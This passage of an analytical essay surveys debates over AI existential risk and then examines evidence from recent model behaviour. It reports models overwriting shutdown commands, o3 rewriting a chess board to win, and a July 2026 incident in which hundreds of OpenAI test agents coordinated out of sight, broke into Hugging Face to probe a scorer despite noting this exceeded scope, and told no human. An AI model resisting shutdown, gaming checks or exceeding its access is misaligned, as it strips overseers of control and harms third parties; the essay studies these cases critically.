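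Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. Roughly, if the options one action leads to include a relabelled copy of the options another leads to, then for any set of rewards, at least as many rearrangements of those rewards favour the action with more options as favour the other. Designers often represent shutdown as a state with no exit, and optimal policies then tend to avoid it. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it best to stay alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's own score.

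The proofs depend on strong assumptions. They cover optimal policies in finite processes whose current state the agent can fully observe. They also count every rearrangement of the rewards equally, though designers usually try to choose a good one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks hide part of the state, and that even superhuman systems seldom learn an optimal policy. They expect their main conclusions to generalise, and *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends a result about power to slightly suboptimal policies. But they only conjecture that optimal policies tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents, and say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power takes power from others.

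### From useful to catastrophic

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow pointed out a gap in Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence. Bostrom reasons that if something would help with most goals, most intelligent agents will pursue it. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him with his goals, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, since he values his time more and would probably fail. A superintelligence whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources first, because that would delay the milk.

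He then asks what a rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were picked at random. He finds slight biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires, and making choices that allow more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival, resources, technology or self-improvement as such, and concludes that the biases he did find "at best weakly support" Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

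Thorstad adds that even a real tendency to seek power falls well short of disaster. He separates three claims:

- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

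The argument for extinction depends on the last claim, and Thorstad thinks most of the evidence supports only Goal Realization. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make the same point using the example of states, which can seek power without destroying every rival, partly because they may care at least a little about the people who live there.

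Thorstad also objects to the theorems themselves. He imagines "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If engineers replace the single "off" state with a big enough Dreamland, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, which makes the threat easy to remove. A clever agent might instead see that these states are much alike and treat them as one. But then the number of states doesn't reliably predict what the agent will do, and the theorem no longer supports the conclusion about shutdown.

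Thorstad also doubts that rearranged rewards reveal much about a particular agent. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, and if blackmail and murder were added to the list, most rearrangements would make him a criminal of some kind. These possibilities don't make him any more likely to hurt her, because he didn't acquire his values from his upbringing at random.

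These objections to the theorems as forecasts succeed, because nobody can calculate the chance of extinction by counting reward functions, and training doesn't choose goals at random. But they don't support the view that machines are safe because they have no values. Thorstad refrains from robbing banks because he has scruples. He expects a superintelligence to behave well because it will be capable of moral learning, and the critics who say that machines lack morals deny that it will have this ability. Gallow warns against assuming that power would have few drawbacks for a superintelligence, since a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, and nobody knows what this one would want. By the same reasoning, if it didn't care about people, harming them would not in itself be a drawback.

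A critic could still say that machines will have no goals at all. Gallow wonders why a system couldn't manage someone's finances or direct air traffic without wanting anything, but sets the question aside for the sake of argument. The orthogonality thesis can't settle whether companies will build systems that pursue their own goals across many situations or only tools that finish one task and stop.

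### Agar's case for learning by degrees

Agar, a philosopher, accepts that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence but sees no reason for alarm. He accuses Bostrom of confusing the claim that we could do little to stop a superintelligence that formed the goal of killing everyone with the claim that progress in AI is likely to produce one. The first may be true, but the second doesn't follow from it, and Bostrom's stories about machines escaping from every trap support only the first.

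Agar then divides unsolved problems into those we can reasonably expect to solve and those we can't. When he wrote, the best electric car could travel 435 kilometres on one charge. Nobody knew exactly how to reach 600, but getting there mostly required battery makers to keep doing what they were doing. We can't reasonably expect to bring back a live Tyrannosaurus from the Cretaceous, because no trend in technology points towards time travel. Agar considers controlling AI, like improving batteries, a problem we can reasonably expect to solve.

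Agar's reason is that machines will gradually learn to act in the world. In 2011 IBM's computer Watson beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. It could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city, but it couldn't plan a trip there. The first machines that can make such plans will be clumsy, he argues, and people will notice when they go wrong. If a system for studying cancer acquired the goal of causing it, it might start recommending tobacco and sunbeds to the people around it. Programmers would then correct it much as parents correct a child, except that they could rewrite "any offending lines of code".

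Agar was right that progress would be gradual. The AI agents of 2026 can make and carry out plans, but they arrived in stages, and people have so far been able to respond to their failures. His method of repair looks less practical now, because engineers train a language model on data instead of writing its behaviour line by line, so there may be no faulty line to find. Thorstad, who is no alarmist, says that such systems remain difficult to interpret and that a machine with harmful goals might have reason to hide them. A battery maker can test a battery by driving the car until it stops, but nobody has an equally simple test for what a machine would do once it no longer needed its makers' approval. Ten years after Agar wrote, Hubinger admitted that Anthropic lacks a plan.

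This doesn't show that the problem is closer to the Tyrannosaurus than to the battery. Good reasons to expect a solution are also reasons to work on one. Batteries improved because people who thought their range was too short worked to extend it. Russell makes a similar point about timing. If astronomers found an asteroid that would hit the Earth in 2069, he argues, nobody would wait until 2068 to prepare. Agar is glad that some people worry about superintelligence, though he compares this to worrying about an invasion from space. He calls the risk low but not zero, and accepts it for the sake of AI's benefits, as a jogger accepts a slightly higher risk of a heart attack that morning.

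### Whether a clever machine would reconsider its goals

Müller and Cannon think the standard argument fails because it uses "intelligence" in two senses. In the first premise, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control, the word means general intelligence, the kind humans have and more of it. In the second, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. If the meaning changes between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

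Müller and Cannon don't think that using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout would repair the argument. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy it, and let the child win. A general intelligence could reconsider its goals in the same way. A purely instrumental chess program can't, but it also knows nothing beyond the board, so it won't seize the power supply to win. To become dangerous, it would have to look beyond the game and realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine able to realise that would never realise that some things matter more than winning.

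The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that a superintelligent machine could certainly question its goal, but would need a standard for comparing that goal with others. If a machine that exists to make paper clips considers whether to protect ecosystems instead, its only standard is the number of paper clips, and by that standard it should nearly always keep its goal. He allows exceptions, such as a more powerful machine threatening to destroy every paper clip unless the first machine changes its goal, and promising it a huge number of them if it does. The first machine would then agree to change its goal because that would lead to more paper clips.

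Häggström admits that his answer fails if three disputed philosophical claims are all true: that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that discovering them compels it to act on them. He doubts that all three are true, but concedes that he has partly assumed they aren't by supposing that a machine can have a stable final goal. Even if all three were true, that would not guarantee our safety. Bostrom considers the possibility that the true morality is to maximise pleasure, in which case a perfectly moral machine might turn our bodies into something that feels more pleasure.

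Häggström has the stronger argument here, because a person can follow a moral argument without sharing its aims, and nobody has shown that a machine couldn't. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that a highly capable instrumental system could do great, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people designed or used it badly, and they recommend further research into existential risk in case they are wrong.

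People who study instrumental rationality have not settled whether an agent's goals would be stable. Gallow finds a bias towards keeping one's desires. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue that rationality in the service of a goal doesn't require an agent to preserve that goal. If they are right, a machine could give up making paper clips without being irrational. It would be harder to predict but no kinder, so its lack of morals would still be no reassurance. Researchers will need experiments to find out whether the systems that companies actually train will hold goals for long enough to act on them in dangerous ways.

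## Positions between the two camps

Some researchers think governments can choose good policies before anyone knows whether machines will hold dangerous goals. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in *AI as Normal Technology*, a widely read paper published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They call electricity and the internet normal technologies too, and they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as those did. They think superintelligence, as people usually imagine it, is an incoherent idea, but they expect AI's capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely, and they propose a policy for catastrophic risks.

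### Slow adoption and human control

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that inventing AI methods is faster than building products with them or getting organisations to change how they work. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because owners had to redesign their factories around production lines to gain much from it. Adoption is slower still where mistakes have serious consequences, because complex models are hard to test for every situation. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

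Slow adoption of new AI methods doesn't protect people from the harms of older ones. Narayanan and Kapoor found that most of about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as estimates of criminal risk, rely on statistical techniques that are decades old, and even a simple formula can discriminate. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, notes that their argument doesn't extend to laws against the harms generative AI does now, such as misinformation and deepfakes. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably agree, since they write that if AI is a normal technology, then discrimination, inequality and mass surveillance matter far more than the catastrophic risks.

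Narayanan and Kapoor want to control AI systems by limiting how much power they gain, meaning their ability to change their surroundings. Many alignment researchers instead expect very capable systems to gain power, and so try to make the systems' goals safe. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer ordinary engineering methods to having a person approve every action, because that person either starts approving everything without looking or loses out to a competitor who skips the check. One such method is "least privilege", which lets a program reach only what its task requires. Another is a circuit breaker, which stops a program when it crosses a preset limit. Mrs Hale's care agency could let its program rearrange most rounds freely but block any rota that cut a client's number of visits until a carer had looked at it. That rule would have caught the single midday visit even though insulin wasn't in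 the records.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss, by which they mean that the true risk may be zero and research could show that it is. The asteroid YR4 posed a similarly uncertain risk. Early in 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Like Agar, Narayanan and Kapoor expect dangerous machines to fail early. A robot told to fetch paperclips "as quickly as possible" might take the order literally and steal them, and its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with something important.

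This is a good answer to worries about a clumsy machine, but a machine that behaves well only during tests would pass every test. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models. They treat it as an engineering problem and point out that testers can catch it by examining a model's internals and using other AI systems. Their optimism therefore depends on testers still being able to catch deception as models get better at it.

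They also concede other severe risks. They leave military AI out of their analysis, and they admit that a company whose AI agent controlled almost every consumer device might cause a catastrophe before the market could punish it. The journalist Derek Thompson accepted their account of jobs but thought AI's unforeseen abilities, including in hacking and biology, justified extraordinary government action. In May 2026 they replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that their argument about misuse had never relied on slow adoption, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change. They accept that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders, as viral malware once did, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk.

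Their remedy is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it wherever it comes from. They want security tests for hospitals and small government agencies as well as technology companies, payments to people who report software flaws, and better screening of orders for synthetic biology. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) sorts their wider proposals into four groups: protecting democratic institutions, building the skills needed for defence, measures that help however AI develops, and measures that assume AI stays under human control. They admit that resilience requires many agencies to work well together, which US federal agencies seldom do.

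About two months after that essay, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had written that AI's risks arise mainly from deployment, not development, but these agents did their damage during a test. The break-in weakens that premise more than it weakens their remedies, because they recommend tighter limits on what an agent can reach and stronger defences at the target.

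*AI as Normal Technology* mainly predicts how fast society will change, so its thesis is hard to test against the latest model, whether that model is poor or excellent. Interest in the essay surged after many people found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing, and the newsletter of the same name warned new supporters that they might have misunderstood it. The essay also predicts that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at two tasks: forecasting events such as elections, and persuading people to act against their own interests. The second prediction is difficult to check because experiments tend to measure agreement or small sacrifices, such as a gift to charity, which people often make willingly. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay from 2026, suggests that the thesis stays popular mainly because people would like it to be true, though that wouldn't make it false.

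### How ordinary harms could lead to collapse

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, rejects the usual division between existential and social risks. Most people who write about extinction describe what she calls a decisive risk, an abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligence. Her accumulative hypothesis is that smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society's systems until an event the society could once have absorbed causes a collapse it can't recover from. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission is minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

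She uses systems analysis, which follows a disturbance as it spreads through a network, grows through feedback and perhaps pushes the whole system past a threshold. Her example is an imagined 2040 in which AI assistants and connected household devices are everywhere. A chain made from its parts, with an invented blackout as the trigger, might run like this:

1. AI systems produce so many convincing fakes that people stop trusting recordings, documents and even messages from friends.
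2. Criminals take over household devices and link them into networks that can attack power grids.
3. Governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with still more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions.
4. Automation has removed nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, too quickly for most workers to retrain.
5. An attack then blacks out several cities for two weeks. Families without wages can't stock up on food, many people disbelieve the official advice about drinking water, and a government that has spied on them can't persuade them to cooperate.

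A prosperous and trusting country would get through the same blackout, but in this scenario each earlier failure has damaged something people need to repair the others. The scenario involves no superintelligence, and most of the early failures are harms that AI ethics researchers already study. AlgorithmWatch's argument about weakened democracies is a short version of the same idea.

Kasirzadeh's argument is weakest at its last step, from a terrible crisis to a permanent one. Countries have recovered from wars that destroyed their economies and their governments together. She says that estimating how close any society is to a threshold is beyond her paper's scope, so she describes a possible route to catastrophe without showing that it is likely. Narayanan and Kapoor share her concern with slow damage, but expect it to come more from the ordinary course of capitalism than from attackers.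 They think the result would be extremely serious but probably not existential.

If Kasirzadeh is right, some work on present harms is also work on existential risk. But that is a poor reason to care about Robert Williams, whom the Detroit police jailed because of a false facial recognition match. His arrest was an injustice even though it probably didn't make the collapse of civilisation more likely. Kasirzadeh herself says that not every social risk has existential implications. If officials ranked harms only by how much they add to the chance of collapse, they could continue to neglect people like Williams.

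### Causes in common

When CNN asked Geoffrey Hinton why he hadn't spoken up after Google fired Timnit Gebru, he said her concerns weren't "as existentially serious" as machines taking over. Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, then research fellows at the Center for AI Safety, objected to this remark in The Boston Globe in 2023. They agreed with the center's statement on extinction risk but argued that present and future harms have the same structural causes. Companies have an incentive to put their own interests first, and when they compete to turn research models into products, they neglect both safety and bias. Harding and Kirk-Giannini therefore see the study of present and future harms as a single field, concerned with how to fit AI into human societies.

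They also partly accept the claim that talk of large-scale risk helps sell AI. Without regulation of both present and future harms, they wrote, such talk "may amount to little more than free advertising for AI companies", however sincere it is. This is unusually good evidence that the two concerns can coexist, because it comes from people inside the organisation that critics accused of causing the distraction.

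Their explanation fits chatbots and recommendation systems better than it fits the Netherlands, where tax officials built and used the risk model without any company pressing them to sell a product. But those officials had to recover enough money to pay for fraud detection, so a broader version of the argument, about institutions that gain when they leave others to bear the harm, applies to them too. Removing a shared cause can help prevent both kinds of harm, but harms that already exist may need separate remedies. A company with no reason to rush would still need one group of experts to find out whether its hiring tool was fair and another to find out whether its agents would stay within their limits.

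### Two arguments for relying on what people can already do

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out three arguments that critics usually make in newspapers and interviews. One is the distraction hypothesis. The other two are that people can prevent a catastrophe by improving their own conduct, and that they can prevent it by intervening along the way.

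The argument from human frailty can be put in four steps:

1. AI can pose an existential risk only in combination with human failings, such as recklessness, selfishness or a lack of foresight.
2. People could therefore reduce the risk by reducing those failings.
3. They have good reasons to do that anyway.
4. So there is little need to spend significant resources on scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover.

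The fourth step doesn't follow. To reduce the failings that matter, people have to know which ones they are, and finding out may require studying the very scenarios that defenders of the argument would set aside. For example, the care agency's failure to record insulin became important only because of how its program used the records. The first step has a problem too, as Swoboda and colleagues point out. If researchers working separately each publish something harmless, and someone combines the results into something dangerous, a defender can say that failing to foresee the combination was a human failing. But then every technological disaster counts as a human failing, and the premise no longer helps anyone decide what to do.

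The argument from checkpoints comes from Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, an essay for Noema in 2023. They observe that one species usually drives another to extinction by competing for resources, hunting it or changing its environment, and that AI can do none of these alone. People supply its electricity and chips. Before it could do without them, somebody would have to automate mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories, and governments could object at each stage. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning as follows:

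1. A superintelligence would have to pass several checkpoints before it could threaten humanity.
2. They include the decision to build it, its dependence on human resources, a fully automated economy, its access to weapons, and people's ability to switch it off.
3. At every checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
4. People can therefore prevent the catastrophe.

The third premise is the weak one. It requires people to recognise that they are about to build a superintelligence and agree to stop. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that they would do either, and note that no leading laboratory joined the pause requested in the 2023 open letter. They trust the later checkpoints even less, arguing that a superintelligence could gain access without permission by hacking into weapons systems, copying itself to other machines and manipulating people. OpenAI's agents, which were far from superintelligent,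 gained access to Hugging Face without its permission.

Swoboda and colleagues assume some of what they need to show, because they start from the usual definition of a superintelligence and then credit it with whatever skill each escape requires. Being better at planning doesn't produce a chip factory, and Richards and colleagues are right that robotics has advanced more slowly than software. But a machine that depends on people needs help from only some of them, and it might get that help by paying or deceiving them. Richards and colleagues suggest countering manipulation with public education and software, much as people now combat phishing. These measures would help, but phishing still works despite them.

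Each group may have an interest in the outcome, since Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google and Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute. The two groups' positions are also closer than they may appear. Richards and colleagues support some research into extinction risk and object only to making it a global priority, and they expect the checkpoints to give warning if the danger grows. A warning is useful only if someone is watching for it and has the authority to act, and both require funding in advance.

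### What safety and ethics researchers both study

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) looked for common ground between AI ethics and AI safety in 3,555 research papers. For AI ethics, they took all 1,775 papers from the field's two main conferences since 2018. AI safety has no equivalent conferences, so they assembled 1,780 papers from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They first compared the vocabulary of the two sets of papers. One of the pair then read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three risks and up to three remedies, using categories from both fields.

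They found that AI ethics and AI safety researchers share worries about opaque models, badly specified requirements, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, undisclosed training data, systems that fail when conditions change, and malicious use. The two groups often approach the same problem differently. For example, ethics researchers ask whether a rejected applicant receives an explanation she can use, while safety researchers trace a model's internal workings to monitor and control it. Some topics belong almost entirely to one field. Only ethics researchers discuss involving the affected people in design, and only safety researchers imagine the world after general AI arrives.

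In a second analysis, the language model GPT-6 Luna scored how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' concerns. It could read all but 19 papers, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh placed 95.4 per cent of those it read under "disengagement". Of the remaining 163, 72 set the two fields' concerns side by side without really connecting them, 59 connected them, and 32 attacked the other field. Attacks were more common in ethics papers (1.48 per cent) than in safety papers (0.34 per cent).

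The first figure sounds worse than it is. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the dispute, but they count any paper that scores low on both scales. A mathematician who studies corrupted training data and never mentions bias is probably just specialising. The scores are also somewhat unreliable. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the model was modest, at 0.48 and 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their scores, so the final agreement isn't fully independent.

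The most promising finding is that both fields distrust the tests used to support safety claims. About three quarters of the papers from each field, 163 in total, raise this issue. One paper from the ethics side argues that many benchmarks never clearly define what they measure. One from the safety side warns that a technique for detecting whether a model represents a sentence as true might only be detecting the word "not". A laboratory claiming that its model is either fair or harmless would have to answer both criticisms.

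### Which remedies serve both aims

Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers can't simply compromise between the two camps, because some measures that reduce one danger increase the other. Other measures are useful whichever camp is right.

Incident reporting is one measure that helps with both present harms and those feared from future systems. A regulator who receives reports from many employers can compare how a hiring tool treats different groups, which no single rejected applicant can do. The same office could collect reports of agents that leave their test environments, so that other laboratories could fix the fault before it causes worse damage. Whoever runs the system has to be responsible for reporting, since the people affected, like the parents in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, may not know that a machine was involved.

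Outside audits also serve both aims, provided that the auditors are independent and can inspect the system. In their May 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor list audits, transparency and legal protection for safety researchers as points both sides agree on, and complain that the federal government has taken no concrete action on them. An audit for bias compares error rates between groups, while an audit for loss of control checks whether an agent takes a forbidden shortcut when it would help, so a system can pass either one and fail the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that, among papers connecting the two fields, 13 of the 38 from safety discuss public oversight, but only 1 of the 21 from ethics does.

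Liability makes companies pay for the damage they cause, which reduces the reward for rushing. Narayanan and Kapoor credit safety regulation with ending similar races in industries such as mining and meatpacking. Liability works best when a court can trace the harm to a product, as with a car crash, and less well with social media, where researchers disagree about cause and effect. It also can't deter a company from risking more damage than it could pay for, so people who fear catastrophe need rules that apply before the harm occurs.

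Licensing is one rule on which the two concerns conflict. A government that fears an uncontrollable machine has good reason to let only a few closely supervised laboratories train the most powerful models. But if the greater danger is that a few companies gain too much power, licences make it worse. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments could enforce such limits for long, because the techniques are well known and AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium.

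Open models, which anyone can download, run and modify, divide people in a similar way. Suppose a company wants to release one that is very good at finding software flaws. A hospital could use it to check its own network without paying a large supplier, and independent researchers could test it for bias. A criminal could also use it to attack the hospital, and nobody could withdraw it once people had copied it. Richards and colleagues warn that limits on open release may hinder transparency and help monopolies. Narayanan and Kapoor say that open models trail the best closed ones by only months, so restrictions gain little time. A few months could still help if the hospital used them to repair its systems. They would help much less with the fear of a machine that nobody can control, unless researchers solved alignment in that time.

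The two aims also compete for staff, even where nobody disagrees in principle. An agency with ten technical experts has to divide them between benefit systems and laboratories training new models. Safeguards can also interfere with one another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for reducing toxic speech in language models have biased them against marginalised groups. An agency that hired only one kind of expert might fix one problem without noticing that it had caused another.

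## What the conduct of recent AI systems shows about machine goals

People easily attribute goals to things they watch. The psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel once showed viewers an animation of a few simple moving shapes, and the viewers described pursuit, conflict, fear and escape. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) discusses this experiment to explain why people so readily credit AI systems with intentions. It suggests the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues specified goals with some independence while people set its objectives and limits. The term suits the care agency's program, but it would be less suitable for a system that started pursuing something nobody specified. Onlookers can't tell from their impressions whether that has happened.

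Three tests can help to distinguish a goal from an impression of one:

- Stability: the system works towards the same outcome when somebody changes the wording, the story or the setting.
- Persistence: when something blocks one route to the outcome, the system finds another.
- Cause: researchers can find what produces the behaviour, inside the system or in its training, and changing that changes the behaviour.

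A system could pass all three tests without feeling or understanding anything, and so without having values in Searle's sense or Véliz's. The care agency's program passes easily. It cuts paid hours in any town, it makes a new rota when a carer falls ill, and a programmer can point to the line of code that counts the hours. A language model has no such line, so researchers have to infer its goals from what it does.

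### Whether models hold consistent values

The simplest way to look for values is to ask a model what it prefers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) examined whether language models only repeat opinions or have coherent values that shape their decisions. They collected models' choices across many scenarios and checked whether a utility function could account for them. Such a function gives every outcome a number, and an agent that follows it always picks the outcome with the higher number.

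Suppose a model would rather save a forest than a museum, and a museum than a bridge. If its choices reflect a numerical value for each outcome, it must also prefer the forest to the bridge. If it picks the bridge, its choices form a loop, and no set of values fits them. Three such choices can come out in eight ways, two of which are loops, so a model that answered by coin toss would produce a loop a quarter of the time. A much lower rate over thousands of sets of three outcomes would suggest that its choices follow an underlying ranking.

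Mazeika and colleagues also ask whether models treat gambles consistently, which is a stricter requirement. The utility of a gamble between outcomes A and B should be the average of their utilities, weighted by probability:

U(gamble) = p × U(A) + (1 − p) × U(B)

If a model values the forest at 10 and the bridge at 2, a gamble with an even chance of saving one or the other is worth 6 to it. If it values the museum at 5, it should prefer that gamble to saving the museum for certain.

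*Utility Engineering* reports that models' preferences become more coherent as the models become more capable. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that people may not be able to steer more autonomous systems just by adjusting their outward behaviour, and they propose methods for changing the preferences themselves. If they are right, this coherence counts against the view that a language model only puts plausible words together, because a model that did only that needn't express consistent preferences.

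But a coherent ranking may not be stable. A model might rank outcomes consistently when researchers word their questions one way and produce a different, equally consistent ranking when they word them another way. A stable ranking would stay the same if researchers reordered the options, added a "no preference" option, translated the questions into another language, or asked the model to answer as somebody else. A ranking that changed would reflect the questionnaire more than the model. Freire and colleagues point out that models' accuracy can decline over a long conversation, and that even consistency doesn't show that a model has the mental states people attribute to it.

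A questionnaire also measures only a model's stated preferences. People often fail to act on the values they report, and the events of July 2026 suggest that AI agents do too. To test persistence, researchers have to give a model a task and put an obstacle in its way.

### Disobedience in the laboratory

In one experiment, researchers had language models play chess against Stockfish, a very strong chess program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 per cent of its games, and DeepSeek's R1 in 8 per cent. In another experiment, researchers gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through to shut down. Some models overwrote the shutdown command, even when the researchers had explicitly told them not to.

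In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues describe both experiments in a critique of research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people don't want a system to have. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and they take the danger seriously. But they think researchers who study scheming are repeating the mistakes of scientists who tried to teach apes to talk.

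In the 1960s and 1970s several apes learned large numbers of signs. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and many researchers believed that she was making up phrases. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped they were right, but when he recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and the trainers and counted the signs, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without noticing. Nim's longest "sentence" had sixteen signs and mostly repeated a demand for an orange. Nim might have learned only that making many signs brought food.

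Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on anecdotes in AI research. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had pretended to be blind so that a worker on the odd-job website TaskRabbit would solve a CAPTCHA for it. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model.

They also complain that many experiments lack a proper comparison. The chess researchers counted any unexpected move as a possible hack because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent, but it might also have just played badly. In a well-known study of "sandbagging" (hiding one's abilities), researchers told the models to give wrong answers, so the models' compliance could be explained by obedience.

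Their most interesting objection is to the stories researchers build around their tests. Nobody worries if a model wavers after being told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better. Summerfield and colleagues argue that a model told both to finish its sums and to shut down is in the same position, and that its wavering looks sinister only because of the subject. Likewise, the researchers who got a model to blackmail a fictional employee admitted that their scenario had closed off other ways for it to reach its goal. Playing a harmful role convincingly in a staged scenario doesn't make a model likely to do the same harm outside it.

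This criticism is strongest against claims about how often models would misbehave in ordinary use. It is weaker against the chess result. Summerfield and colleagues accept that o3 tried to cheat, because changing the position on the board can't be explained as a poor move. The comparison to wavering between two desserts also fits some shutdown trials badly, because the models interfered with the shutdown even though researchers had expressly forbidden it.

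Researchers who build elaborate scenarios can reply that they want to find out what a model might do, much as a car maker crashes cars on purpose. One team, which got a model to trade shares on inside information and then lie about it, called its result an existence proof and declined to draw conclusions about how common such behaviour would be. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but the experiment still doesn't meet the stability test, because a single scenario can't show that the model would behave the same way in a different one.

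### What the agents did in July 2026

AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The test did not include a story written to tempt them. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent is given a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a secret piece of data, known as a flag. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It intended the agents to have no access to the internet or to one another, and under their instructions, an agent would fail if it got the flag by any route except the specified flaw.

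Many of the agents had no honest way to succeed. The ExploitGym paper estimates that between 30 and 40 per cent of its target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

On 8 July an agent stuck on one of these tasks left a request for help in a shared internal service, and other agents began to reply. By 13 July roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

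Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any of their tasks. But they had also read the research paper about ExploitGym, and from it they inferred that an automated scorer would read the record of each run and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents attacked another company to learn about this check. OpenAI wasn't running one, so an agent could have submitted its flag and received full marks without the attack.

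Wijk and colleagues examined the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons at once.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
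| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Understanding the scorer seemed to be the main motive of about 60 agents, and finding solutions or records the main motive of about 30. These figures are rough because the agents' records were far too long for three people to read. An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, sorted them instead, and Wijk and colleagues had no time to check its work closely. They warn that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on Sol, and nearly all the rest ran on an unreleased research model. METR took no payment for the work, but OpenAI supplied computing credits worth about $400,000 and could redact the report. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note it, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions.

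In the records that METR saw in August, agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One noted that "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope" and then carried on, because its task was impossible and its peers were already attacking. These records make it hard to maintain the more innocent picture given in early accounts. At the end of July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents may not have regarded what they were doing as cheating, and cited a Hugging Face employee who thought that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

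A few agents held back. One called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another blocked a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because that would be social engineering, which means manipulating people to gain access. This second agent had found some of the credentials for the attack. No agent told a human what was happening, and the search found at most six that considered doing so.

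This matters for *Utility Engineering* because many of these agents, if given a questionnaire that week, would presumably have answered that breaking into another company's systems is wrong. Their written reasoning shows that a model can produce the right moral judgment and then act against it, as Russell warned.

### Applying the three tests

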